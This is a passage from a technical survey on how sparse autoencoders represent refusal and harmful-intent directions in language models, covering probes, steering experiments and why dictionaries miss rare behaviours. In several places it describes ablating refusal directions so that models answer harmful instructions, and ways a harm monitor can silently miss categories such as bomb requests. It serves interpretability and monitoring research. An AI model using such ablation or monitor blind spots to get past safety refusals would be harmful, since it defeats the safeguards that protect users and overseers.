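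Suppose harmful prompts in the training data differ from harmless ones in two readings, one for intent and one for writing style. Each reading has a gap of 2 between the classes and a spread of 0.5 within each class, and the two vary independently within each class. The SAE halves the gap in the intent reading, leaves its spread at 0.5 and reconstructs style perfectly. The original probe gave the two readings equal weight, but a probe refitted to the reconstructions gives style twice as much weight as intent. Both probes are then tested on new text where harmful and harmless prompts have the same style on average.

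| Probe | AUROC on familiar text | AUROC on new text |
|---|---|---|
| On the original activations | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| Refitted on the reconstructions | 0.999 | 0.736 |

SAE reconstruction seems to lower the probe's score by 0.001 on familiar text and lowers it by 0.241 on new text. Most of the drop occurs because the refitted probe relies more heavily on style. A probe that used only the reconstructed intent reading would have scored 0.92 on both kinds of text.

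Unfamiliar text can also make the reconstruction worse. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to text and examined an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2. Reconstruction error and the number of spurious active latents both increased as the text moved further from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a related problem with new combinations of familiar concepts. If concepts A and B occur together in training, and so do B and C, the encoder may incorrectly encode a prompt that combines A with C. A familiar harmful request inside a new jailbreak is one such combination.

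The DeepMind figures are consistent with either a refitted probe that relied on the wrong cue or an SAE that reconstructed the new prompts badly. Both would produce a small loss on familiar prompts and a larger one on new prompts. Applying the original probe unchanged to the reconstructions of the new prompts would help tell these explanations apart, because that probe can't shift its weight to another cue. If its AUROC held while the refitted probe's fell, the refitted probe's choice of cues would be the more likely cause.

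## Does a latent that matches a behaviour direction control the behaviour?

A latent can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without affecting how the model responds to them. Researchers often look for a latent that resembles a behaviour direction and then try to change the behaviour by adjusting that latent, for example by raising its strength to make the model refuse. Whether this works depends heavily on how they choose the latent.

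### Pointing, firing and controlling

The statement that an SAE has a latent for refusal can mean any of these:

- The latent's decoder direction has a high cosine with the refusal direction.
- The latent is active on prompts that the model refuses and inactive on the rest.
- Changing the latent's strength changes whether the model refuses.

A high cosine doesn't show when the latent is active, because the cosine uses only the decoder, while the encoder determines which latents are active. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a latent has the decoder direction (1, 0) and the encoder weights (1, −1). The cosine is 1, but on a refused prompt with the activation (2, 3), the latent's score is 2 − 3 = −1, so it stays inactive. In a TopK SAE, a latent with a positive score also stays inactive if k other latents have higher scores.

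A latent that is active on the right prompts may still have no influence on the model's response. It might activate on the phrase "how to build a bomb" while later layers compute the refusal from other directions. The neuron that detected French text but hardly affected the loss of a larger model was an example of this.

A failed ablation isn't proof that the latent is irrelevant, though. Setting latent j to zero changes the activation to

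x′ = x − zⱼ dⱼ

Suppose an activation's projection onto the refusal direction is 10. If a latent has a strength of 4 and a unit-length decoder direction at cosine 0.5 to the refusal direction, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 of that projection, and ablating it leaves 8. The remaining 8 comes from other latents, the decoder bias and the reconstruction error, and may be enough to cause a refusal.

Steering adds a multiple of dⱼ to the activation without using the encoder, so it can work with a latent that is never active when the behaviour occurs naturally. Researchers also usually keep the reconstruction error in the activation when they steer, so successful steering doesn't show that the behaviour would still occur if the model received only the reconstruction.

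### An audit with known features

Nobody knows the true directions of a language model's features, so it is hard to check how often a latent with a high cosine similarity to a direction also controls the behaviour. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network with known features. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each feature is off 95% of the time. The network learned to represent the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10.

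Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-number activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine. To test a match, Bal switched on one feature by itself, encoded the activation, set the matched latent to zero, decoded the result and ran the network's output stage. The score, called ablation specificity, is

specificity = (drop in the target feature's output) / (average absolute change in the other features' outputs)

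If the target drops by 0.5 and the others move by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means ablation affected the target about as much as it affected the others on average.

The audit covered two TopK SAEs. With k = 4, every feature matched a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and the median specificity was 168.8. With k = 13, few features had such a match, and the median specificity was zero. In 17 of that SAE's 22 pairs, the matched latent never activated in 500 samples containing the feature, so setting it to zero changed nothing.

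Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657, so the cosine accounts for about 43% of the variation in log specificity. In a later run with stricter control over randomness, the correlation was 0.859 within the better SAE and 0.471 within the worse one, so the cosine was less informative in the SAE that needed checking more. Both figures exclude latents that were never active, which are the most serious failures.

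The abstract overstates one result by describing the 17 inactive latents as up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold. The 77% is 17 out of all 22 pairs, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In the later run, 18 features passed in the worse SAE, and 3 of them had inactive latents. In the better SAE, all 22 passed, and 2 had inactive latents. The counts changed a lot between runs of the same design, so they are poor estimates of how often a matching latent is inactive.

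The most striking failures occurred because features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions in the toy network (cosine −0.9998), and the better SAE had a single latent for both. This latent was active on every sample of feature 1, where its specificity was 535. On feature 8 its score was negative, so the encoder set it to zero, even though the latent's absolute cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997.

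Yet when Bal added the latent's direction with a negative sign, feature 8's output rose with a specificity of 310. The latent could control feature 8 even though it could not detect it. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have revealed this problem before any experiment. The sign wouldn't help with the other kind of failure, in the worse SAE, where some latents pointed the right way but other latents kept taking the 13 available places.

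Bal also tested an openly available SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each defined by 8 prompts about the concept and 8 others. The target directions were differences of means, and the threshold for a match was a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active. The median specificity was 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so ablating a typical match may have affected its own concept no more than the others.

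One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosines were as high as 0.70, which random directions would rarely reach. The random-direction baseline therefore wouldn't have flagged this latent, but a comparison with arbitrary groups of prompts might have.

### Fifteen dictionaries for an astronomy model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested whether investigators can avoid bad latents by choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction. The test ran the same steering experiment on 15 SAEs. The model, AION-1, is an astronomical transformer rather than a language model. It estimates properties of galaxies, such as brightness and distance, from images, spectra and catalogue data.

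One of the model's inputs is a map that marks where a survey's software detected an object. When Kendiukhov moved this map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the model's estimate of the galaxy's brightness in one colour band changed by a median of 79%. To control this dependence on the map, Kendiukhov took the difference between the mean activations for correct and displaced maps and added it to activations from displaced maps. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness that comes back.

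The SAEs had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time, and some differed only in their random starting weights. Kendiukhov built a steering vector from each SAE, using the latents whose activity differed most between correct and displaced maps. All steering vectors had the same length.

| Steering vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| SAE latents, worst of 15 SAEs | 26.0% |
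| SAE latents, median | 52.2% |
| SAE latents, best | 74.7% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |

All 15 SAEs beat the random direction, so their latents carried a usable signal. Thirteen of the SAEs did worse than the difference of means, which needs no training.

Better reconstruction didn't predict better steering. The SAE with the lowest FVU, 0.023, recovered 53.5%, while the SAE with the highest recovery also had the highest FVU, 0.067. Across the published values for all 15 SAEs, the rank correlation between FVU and recovery is about 0.25, so worse reconstruction was weakly associated with better steering, though 15 SAEs are too few to establish a trend.

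Three SAEs with 2,048 latents, 32 of them active, differed only in their random start. All three had an FVU of 0.049, but their recoveries were 45.5%, 62.8% and 63.9%. This result and the comparison of six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B both give reason to doubt that FVU predicts how latents affect behaviour.

The experiment used only one layer of one model. Kendiukhov also chose latents by how much their activity changed with the map, not by what happened when their strengths changed. An SAE with low recovery may therefore have contained better latents that this method missed.

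### Predicting an intervention from activation statistics

Researchers usually choose latents by their activity, ranking them by correlation with the behaviour, by difference in average activation between classes, or by the weight a probe gives them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked what these rankings show about the effect of intervening on a latent.

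In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a feature-importance test ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation less. The researchers selected this example afterwards because it showed a contrast, so it only illustrates the problem.

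Natural prompts don't show what happens when one part of an activation changes on its own. Suppose two entries of the activation are equal on every natural prompt, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry can predict the output perfectly, but steering along that entry does nothing. If the output depended on the first entry instead, the activations and outputs on those prompts would be the same, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the two cases.

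Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves activations, on average, outside the directions in which they vary across prompts, the data are compatible with any size and either sign of effect. The proof allows for a broad class of possible response functions. Someone with access to the model doesn't have to guess, because the gradient of the output F with respect to the activation H measures the response directly. For an intervention that adds Δ(H) to the activation, the paper defines the attribution as

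α = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇F(H)

This is the effect the intervention would have if the model responded linearly, and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it.

Guo and colleagues split the gap between a linear probe's prediction and the attribution into three sources. First, the model's response may be nonlinear, so the slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. Second, other parts of the activation may move together with the latent on natural prompts but stay fixed during the intervention, as in the example with two equal entries. Third, the size of the change in an ablation depends on the prompt, and the model may be more sensitive where the change is larger.

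They measured the gap for four models with openly available SAEs, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or language and doing simple arithmetic. The second column gives the median ratio of the attribution to the probe's prediction for steering. The other columns give the share of single-latent ablations that had any effect for which each method correctly predicted the direction of change.

| Model | Attribution / probe prediction | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe |
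|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probes typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 40. Their predictions of the effect's sign scored below chance, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no effect when a latent is active only on earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents had a measurable attribution but a probe prediction close to zero.

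In 28 comparisons by Guo and colleagues, attribution was also better than activation statistics at identifying the latent with the largest steering effect. Attribution ranked that latent first 16 times, compared with 3 times for the feature-importance test and once for the size of the probe coefficient. These latents had already passed the feature-importance test, so activation statistics may still be useful for listing candidates.

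Attribution matched the effect of very small steering steps almost exactly, as expected of a gradient. It nearly always gave the right sign even when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents. Forcing a model to refuse may take steps in that range, and none of the tasks concerned refusal, so an investigator would still have to run the intervention.

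### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with SAEs to simpler ways of getting a language model to include a concept in its answers. The tests covered two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

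The main alternatives were prompting, finetuning, linear probes and the difference of means. Methods that needed labelled data got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

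An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score 0, so steering hard enough to make the text incoherent earns no credit. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. SAEs scored lower than the difference of means, both for steering and for detecting whether a concept was present in a text. The only activation-based method that came close to prompting and finetuning was the researchers' own new method, which trains a single direction on labelled data for both tasks.

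The descriptions could be part of the problem, because they summarise the text on which a latent is active, and that alone is weak evidence of what the latent does when its strength is raised. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right latents, and they proposed using an output score to select them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used that score in a new procedure for selecting latents for Gemma-2-9B. They started from Stack Exchange posts, which users label with tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the others. They then dropped latents with a low output score and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair. According to them, AxBench had used one strength for all latents.

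With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a method that uses less compute than full finetuning, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions.

The two studies answer different questions. AxBench shows that the difference of means from a small labelled set usually steers better than a latent chosen because its description matches a named concept. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some latents steer well and that labelled examples help to find them, but they kept only the most promising pairs. Someone investigating refusal can't switch to another behaviour just because it has a better latent. The LoRA result also came from AxBench, so the two methods weren't necessarily steering towards the same concepts.

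### Steering towards refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a latent by its effect on refusal. They recorded which latents were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then fixed candidate latents at a high strength, one at a time, and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. The table gives results for the most effective latent at two strengths and for a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. MMLU is a set of exam questions and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

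| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent at strength 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent at strength 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The latent clearly drives refusal but isn't specific to it. The steered model got more MMLU and GSM8K questions wrong, without refusing to answer them. Raising a latent related to Western philosophy also reduced accuracy, in some cases by more, which suggests that the drop comes from this way of steering rather than from refusal in particular.

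He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar search on two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They picked the layer with Arditi and colleagues' procedure for finding a refusal direction. From the latents active on at least five tokens of a single refusal to help with hacking, they kept the one that steered best. They then added that latent's decoder direction to the activation at every token except the first. The table shows how often the larger model refused prompts from XSTest and from a mixture of other datasets.

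| Prompts | No steering | Random latent | Refusal latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 68.5% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| XSTest, safe | 3.2% | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| Mixture, unsafe | 76.0% | 1.2% | 93.0% |
| Mixture, safe | 0.8% | 4.3% | 28.5% |

Refusals of safe prompts rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones, partly because the model already refused more of the unsafe ones. The goal was to make the model refuse everything, so both increases count as control over refusal. They don't suggest that the latent made the model better at recognising harm. The effects were mostly weaker in the smaller model, where refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 59.5% to 76%.

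The random latent is a weak control. Steering with it nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts, so steering at this strength probably disrupted the model's answers in general. He et al. counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so garbled text would usually count as compliance. They also chose the steering strength using the same datasets on which they report results, which probably makes the refusal latent look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

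Steering with the difference of means would have been a more useful comparison. He and colleagues had already computed that direction to choose the layer, but they don't report refusal rates for steering with it, so the study doesn't show whether the latent steers better or worse than the refusal direction.

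## Why does a dictionary miss some behaviours?

Steering with a refusal latent is possible only if the dictionary has one. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them for whatever most reduces the average loss over the training text. A behaviour that matters a lot to an auditor may be so rare in that text that a latent for it would barely reduce the loss.

### Rare concepts and common ones

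Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens and adds a component of length s to the activation. If no latent reproduces this component, the squared error rises by s² on those tokens and by p × s² on average over all tokens. A dedicated latent would remove that error, but when latents are scarce, the concept gets one only if p × s² is larger than the error reduction from using the latent for something else.

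The table compares a rare, strong concept with a common, weak one.

| Concept | Frequency | Length | Squared error when present | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 1 token in 100,000 | 20 | 400 | 0.004 |
| Common and weak | 1 token in 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |

If the SAE has one spare latent, using it for the common concept reduces the average error ten times as much as using it for the rare one. The rare concept then adds to the error on every token where it occurs. To reduce the error equally, the rare concept would need a length of about 63 instead of 20, or ten times the frequency. It could be more frequent in different training text. In a dataset where one token in 1,000 has the rare concept, its average contribution is 0.4, much larger than the common concept's.

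A strict limit on active latents has its greatest effect on weak concepts, rather than on rare ones as a narrow dictionary does. Under an L1 penalty λ, a latent settles at the strength s − λ/2, as shown earlier, and lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² on each token where it is active. With λ = 2, the average reduction is about 0.0036 for the rare concept and 0.01 for the common one, so the gap narrows from a factor of 10 to less than 3.

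A new latent reduces reconstruction error less when the dictionary already has latents for related concepts. If latents for crime and violence already reproduce three-quarters of the rare component's squared length, a dedicated latent can remove only the remaining quarter. That quarter may distinguish a request for help with a crime from a news report about one.

Rare concepts also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) considers concepts whose frequency is proportional to i^(−α), where i is the concept's frequency rank. Under ordinary gradient descent, the slowest of K concepts takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest to reach the same fractional reduction in error. For 16,384 concepts and α = 0.5, that is at least 128 times as long. Training may therefore stop before a rare concept gets a latent, even if the concept would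 justify one. The paper proposes an optimiser that cancels the effect of frequency on learning speed.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues checked how a concept's frequency relates to whether their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet have a latent for it. They chose 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. To look for a concept's latent, they gave the model a prompt that named the concept and had Claude describe the five most active latents at the last token. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

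Concepts that were common in the training text nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning latents active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had 34 million latents but only about 12 million live ones, so its 50% point was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

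Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues point out that the reconstruction may still contain a concept without its own latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

They couldn't tell whether the SAEs' training text or the model's mattered, because the two were very similar. Frequency also doesn't explain everything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found fewer language-specific latents for English, German, French, Spanish and Italian than for other languages, although these five dominated the SAE's training data. English made up 74% of the documents. A concept that common also shapes the average activation, which the decoder bias can reproduce without a latent, but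 this wouldn't explain the result for Italian, which made up under 4% of the documents.

### The same model with web text and with chats

The 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, on the refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, compared SAEs trained on different text. The researchers trained two ReLU SAEs on 400 million tokens each, both on the model's middle layer and with 32,768 latents. One used web text from the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Both datasets used the model's chat formatting.

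| SAE trained on | Explained variance on chats | L0 on chats | Explained variance on web text | L0 on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |
| Chats | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |

On chats, the SAEs' explained variance differs by less than six percentage points. To test how well each SAE could express refusal, the researchers ranked its latents by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless instructions. They then took the top k latents and fitted new coefficients to bring their weighted sum as close as possible to the refusal direction. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to get closer to that direction than the chat SAE did with one.

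The latents also differed. In the chat SAE, the top two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third was active at the end of harmless ones. The web SAE's top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". This fits the frequency argument, because web pages often mention bombs but seldom contain requests for help building one.

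The researchers then removed the direction of each SAE's best-matching latent from every token and layer while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction suppressed refusals more than removing the web latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

Two more SAEs were trained on activations from the base model, the version before chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

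The experiment covered one very small model and one SAE design, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text. Some of the difference could come from the random starting weights, though chat text gave better results with both versions of the model. The count of 32 also depends on how the web latents were ranked, and a better ranking might have needed fewer.

### Later tests on larger chat models

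*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 12 to 16 on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. By the bound given earlier, the minimum share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction misses fell from 26% to 4%, though the paper describes the change as slightly higher fidelity. On ordinary text, the original and fine-tuned SAEs had similar cross-entropy scores.

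Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested whether SAEs trained on a base model still work after chat training. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text for six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from web text to chats raised the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Qwen's SAEs got only slightly worse, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data.

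The refusal direction was reconstructed much less accurately than these averages suggest. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers ranked latents by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, then fitted non-negative coefficients to match the chat model's refusal direction. They ranked the latents once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's.

| Latents used | Cosine, latents chosen on the chat model | Cosine, latents chosen on the base model |
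|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.51 means that the latents account for about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. Fitting 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically give a cosine of no more than 0.17, so the latents do capture part of the direction, but they miss most of it. Some of the rest is probably in other latents, because the method leaves out any that are more active on harmless instructions. The full reconstruction could therefore have a cosine considerably higher than 0.51.

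The partial direction still had a strong effect. Removing it cut the share of safe answers to harmful instructions from about 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless instructions. Removing the version built from latents chosen on the base model left about 70% of answers safe, and adding that version induced hardly any refusals.

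Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same in the two selections. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing latents are active, which they call feature drift, and doesn't create new concepts. Their evidence comes from the quarter of the refusal direction that the 64 latents express. The other three-quarters could include directions that chat training added, which an SAE trained on the base model could not have learned.

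### One behaviour spread over many latents

A dictionary can also contain all the information about a behaviour and still have no latent for it. One form of this is feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that general concept.

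Splitting can make a search fail without increasing the reconstruction error. Suppose an SAE has 20 latents for 20 kinds of harmful request, each kind makes up 5% of the harmful prompts, and no latent is ever active on a harmless one. Together the latents identify every harmful prompt. But each latent is inactive on 95% of them and has an AUROC of only 0.525, so a search that ranks single latents would probably miss them all.

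### When a specific latent silences a general one

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent works on most examples, but does not activate on those where a more specific latent is active. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption can lower the loss without affecting the reconstruction when one concept occurs only together with another.

For example, suppose every harmful request adds (1, 0) to the activation and requests about bombs also add (0, 1), so a bomb request's activation is (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, reconstructing this activation takes two active latents, with strengths adding up to 2. If the bomb latent instead points along (1, 1), it can reconstruct the activation by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are equally good, but the second has a lower L1 penalty, so training favours it.

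The latent for harmful requests is then active on requests about fraud and theft but not on requests about bombs. Someone using it as a monitor would miss a whole category of dangerous requests, and someone testing it only on bomb requests would conclude that it has nothing to do with harm. Neither explained variance nor the retained share of the behaviour direction would reveal these problems.

### Too few or too many active latents

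A low L0 can make latents combine concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose concept A contributes (1, 0), concept B contributes (0, 1), and B is present on half of the tokens that have A. Suppose also that the SAE can use only one latent on each of these tokens. If the latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A occurs alone and 1 when both occur, for an average of 0.5. If it points along the mixture (0.85, 0.53), the average is 0.19, so minimising squared error produces a latent that matches neither concept's direction.

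Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with synthetic data containing 50 known features, 11 of them active at a time on average. When they allowed only 5 active latents, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built from the correct features, but all of the trained SAE's latents were mixtures of features. Concepts that rarely occur together caused a similar problem, because latents picked up negative components of one another.

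Allowing 18 active latents also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, likewise argues that a limit that is too low does more immediate harm than one that is too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with too few active latents and then raised the number to 11, the SAE didn't fully recover, but it did recover when they began with too many.

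For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, SAEs with 32,768 latents did best on probing tasks at an L0 of around 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that openly available SAEs often have an L0 below 100. To find a suitable L0 without labelled data, they propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which increases when the same concepts are mixed into several latents. They recommend this mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, since the average can stay almost flat over a wide range of L0.

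If refusal usually occurs alongside violent or sexual content, an SAE with too low an L0 may learn only latents that mix refusal with those topics. Such a latent could activate on a harmless question about a war and point well away from the refusal direction.

### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents just because they started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, counted latents as shared if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 under one-to-one matching. When the SAEs were trained on the Pile, 54% of latents were shared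 for GPT-2 and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Short training may explain part of this. Cho and colleagues trained on 100 to 150 million tokens. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear converged while agreement between decoders is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the agreement.

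However, it doesn't remove the problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on a billion tokens. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. In SAEs trained on 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8%.

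Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more often to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or next-token loss, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But both tests average over general text, so a latent for a rare behaviour would also look unimportant.

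As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same directions in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs learned the other 80 features reliably. They also recovered the plane each time, but divided it differently. If several kinds of refusal share a small subspace like this, one seed could produce a clear refusal latent and another none, even if both SAEs reconstructed equally well.

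Raising L0, as advised, can increase the unstable share. In the TopK SAEs, that share rose from 5% to 12% when the number of active latents went from 32 to 80. JumpReLU SAEs had an unstable share of only 3 to 5% and similar explained variance at their higher L0 values, so the increase depends on the SAE design.

### How well the remedies work

Widening the dictionary captured many of the missing rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. For example, the two larger SAEs had latents about earthquakes that the smallest lacked. But the share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 65% in the largest, so much of the extra width went unused. Widening also makes splitting more likely and leaves most of the nonlinear error in place.

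The best-matching latent's score can rise with dictionary width even if the dictionary has learned nothing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts in images and found that an untrained SAE's scores rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Comparing narrow and wide SAEs therefore requires an untrained baseline at each width.

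The best evidence that training SAEs on text from the relevant domain helps is for refusal, from the Qwen and Gemma experiments. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the reward models that score answers during training, also found that SAEs extracted safety-related features less well without fine-tuning on safety data. At Google DeepMind, fine-tuning SAEs on chats narrowed the gap between SAE-based probes and ordinary linear probes for harmful intent but didn't close it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text and found a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, with less of it predictable by a linear regression. This would be expected if the extra latents had captured missing directions and left the nonlinear part of the error.

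An SAE that improves on one domain can get worse on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an entire SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on United Nations debates. Its explained variance rose from 69% to 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general text.

To avoid this, Koriagin and colleagues kept the original SAE unchanged and trained a second one to predict its reconstruction error on the new domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs:

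x ≈ x̂ + ε̂

The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. It had no decoder bias, so it contributed nothing when no latents were active. The table shows the explained variance before and after adding it, for their own Qwen SAE and for a Llama Scope SAE.

| Domain | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% | 55% | 70% |
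| Russian text | 46% | 73% | 66% | 71% |
| United Nations debates | 69% | 77% | 67% | 76% |

Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the Qwen SAE and training only those worked equally well on the debates, with an L0 of 64 instead of 61. Most of the benefit seems to come from training new latents on the domain while leaving the old ones unchanged. Koriagin and colleagues didn't test a behaviour direction, so it isn't known whether a second SAE trained on chats would recover refusal. That SAE could recover only what is in the first one's reconstruction error, and absorption and splitting can leave no such error.

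Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by adding up several reconstruction losses, each using only the first m latents for a different m. The first few latents therefore have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without later, more specific latents to fill the gaps, which encourages them to represent general concepts. In a toy model from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE's general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features.

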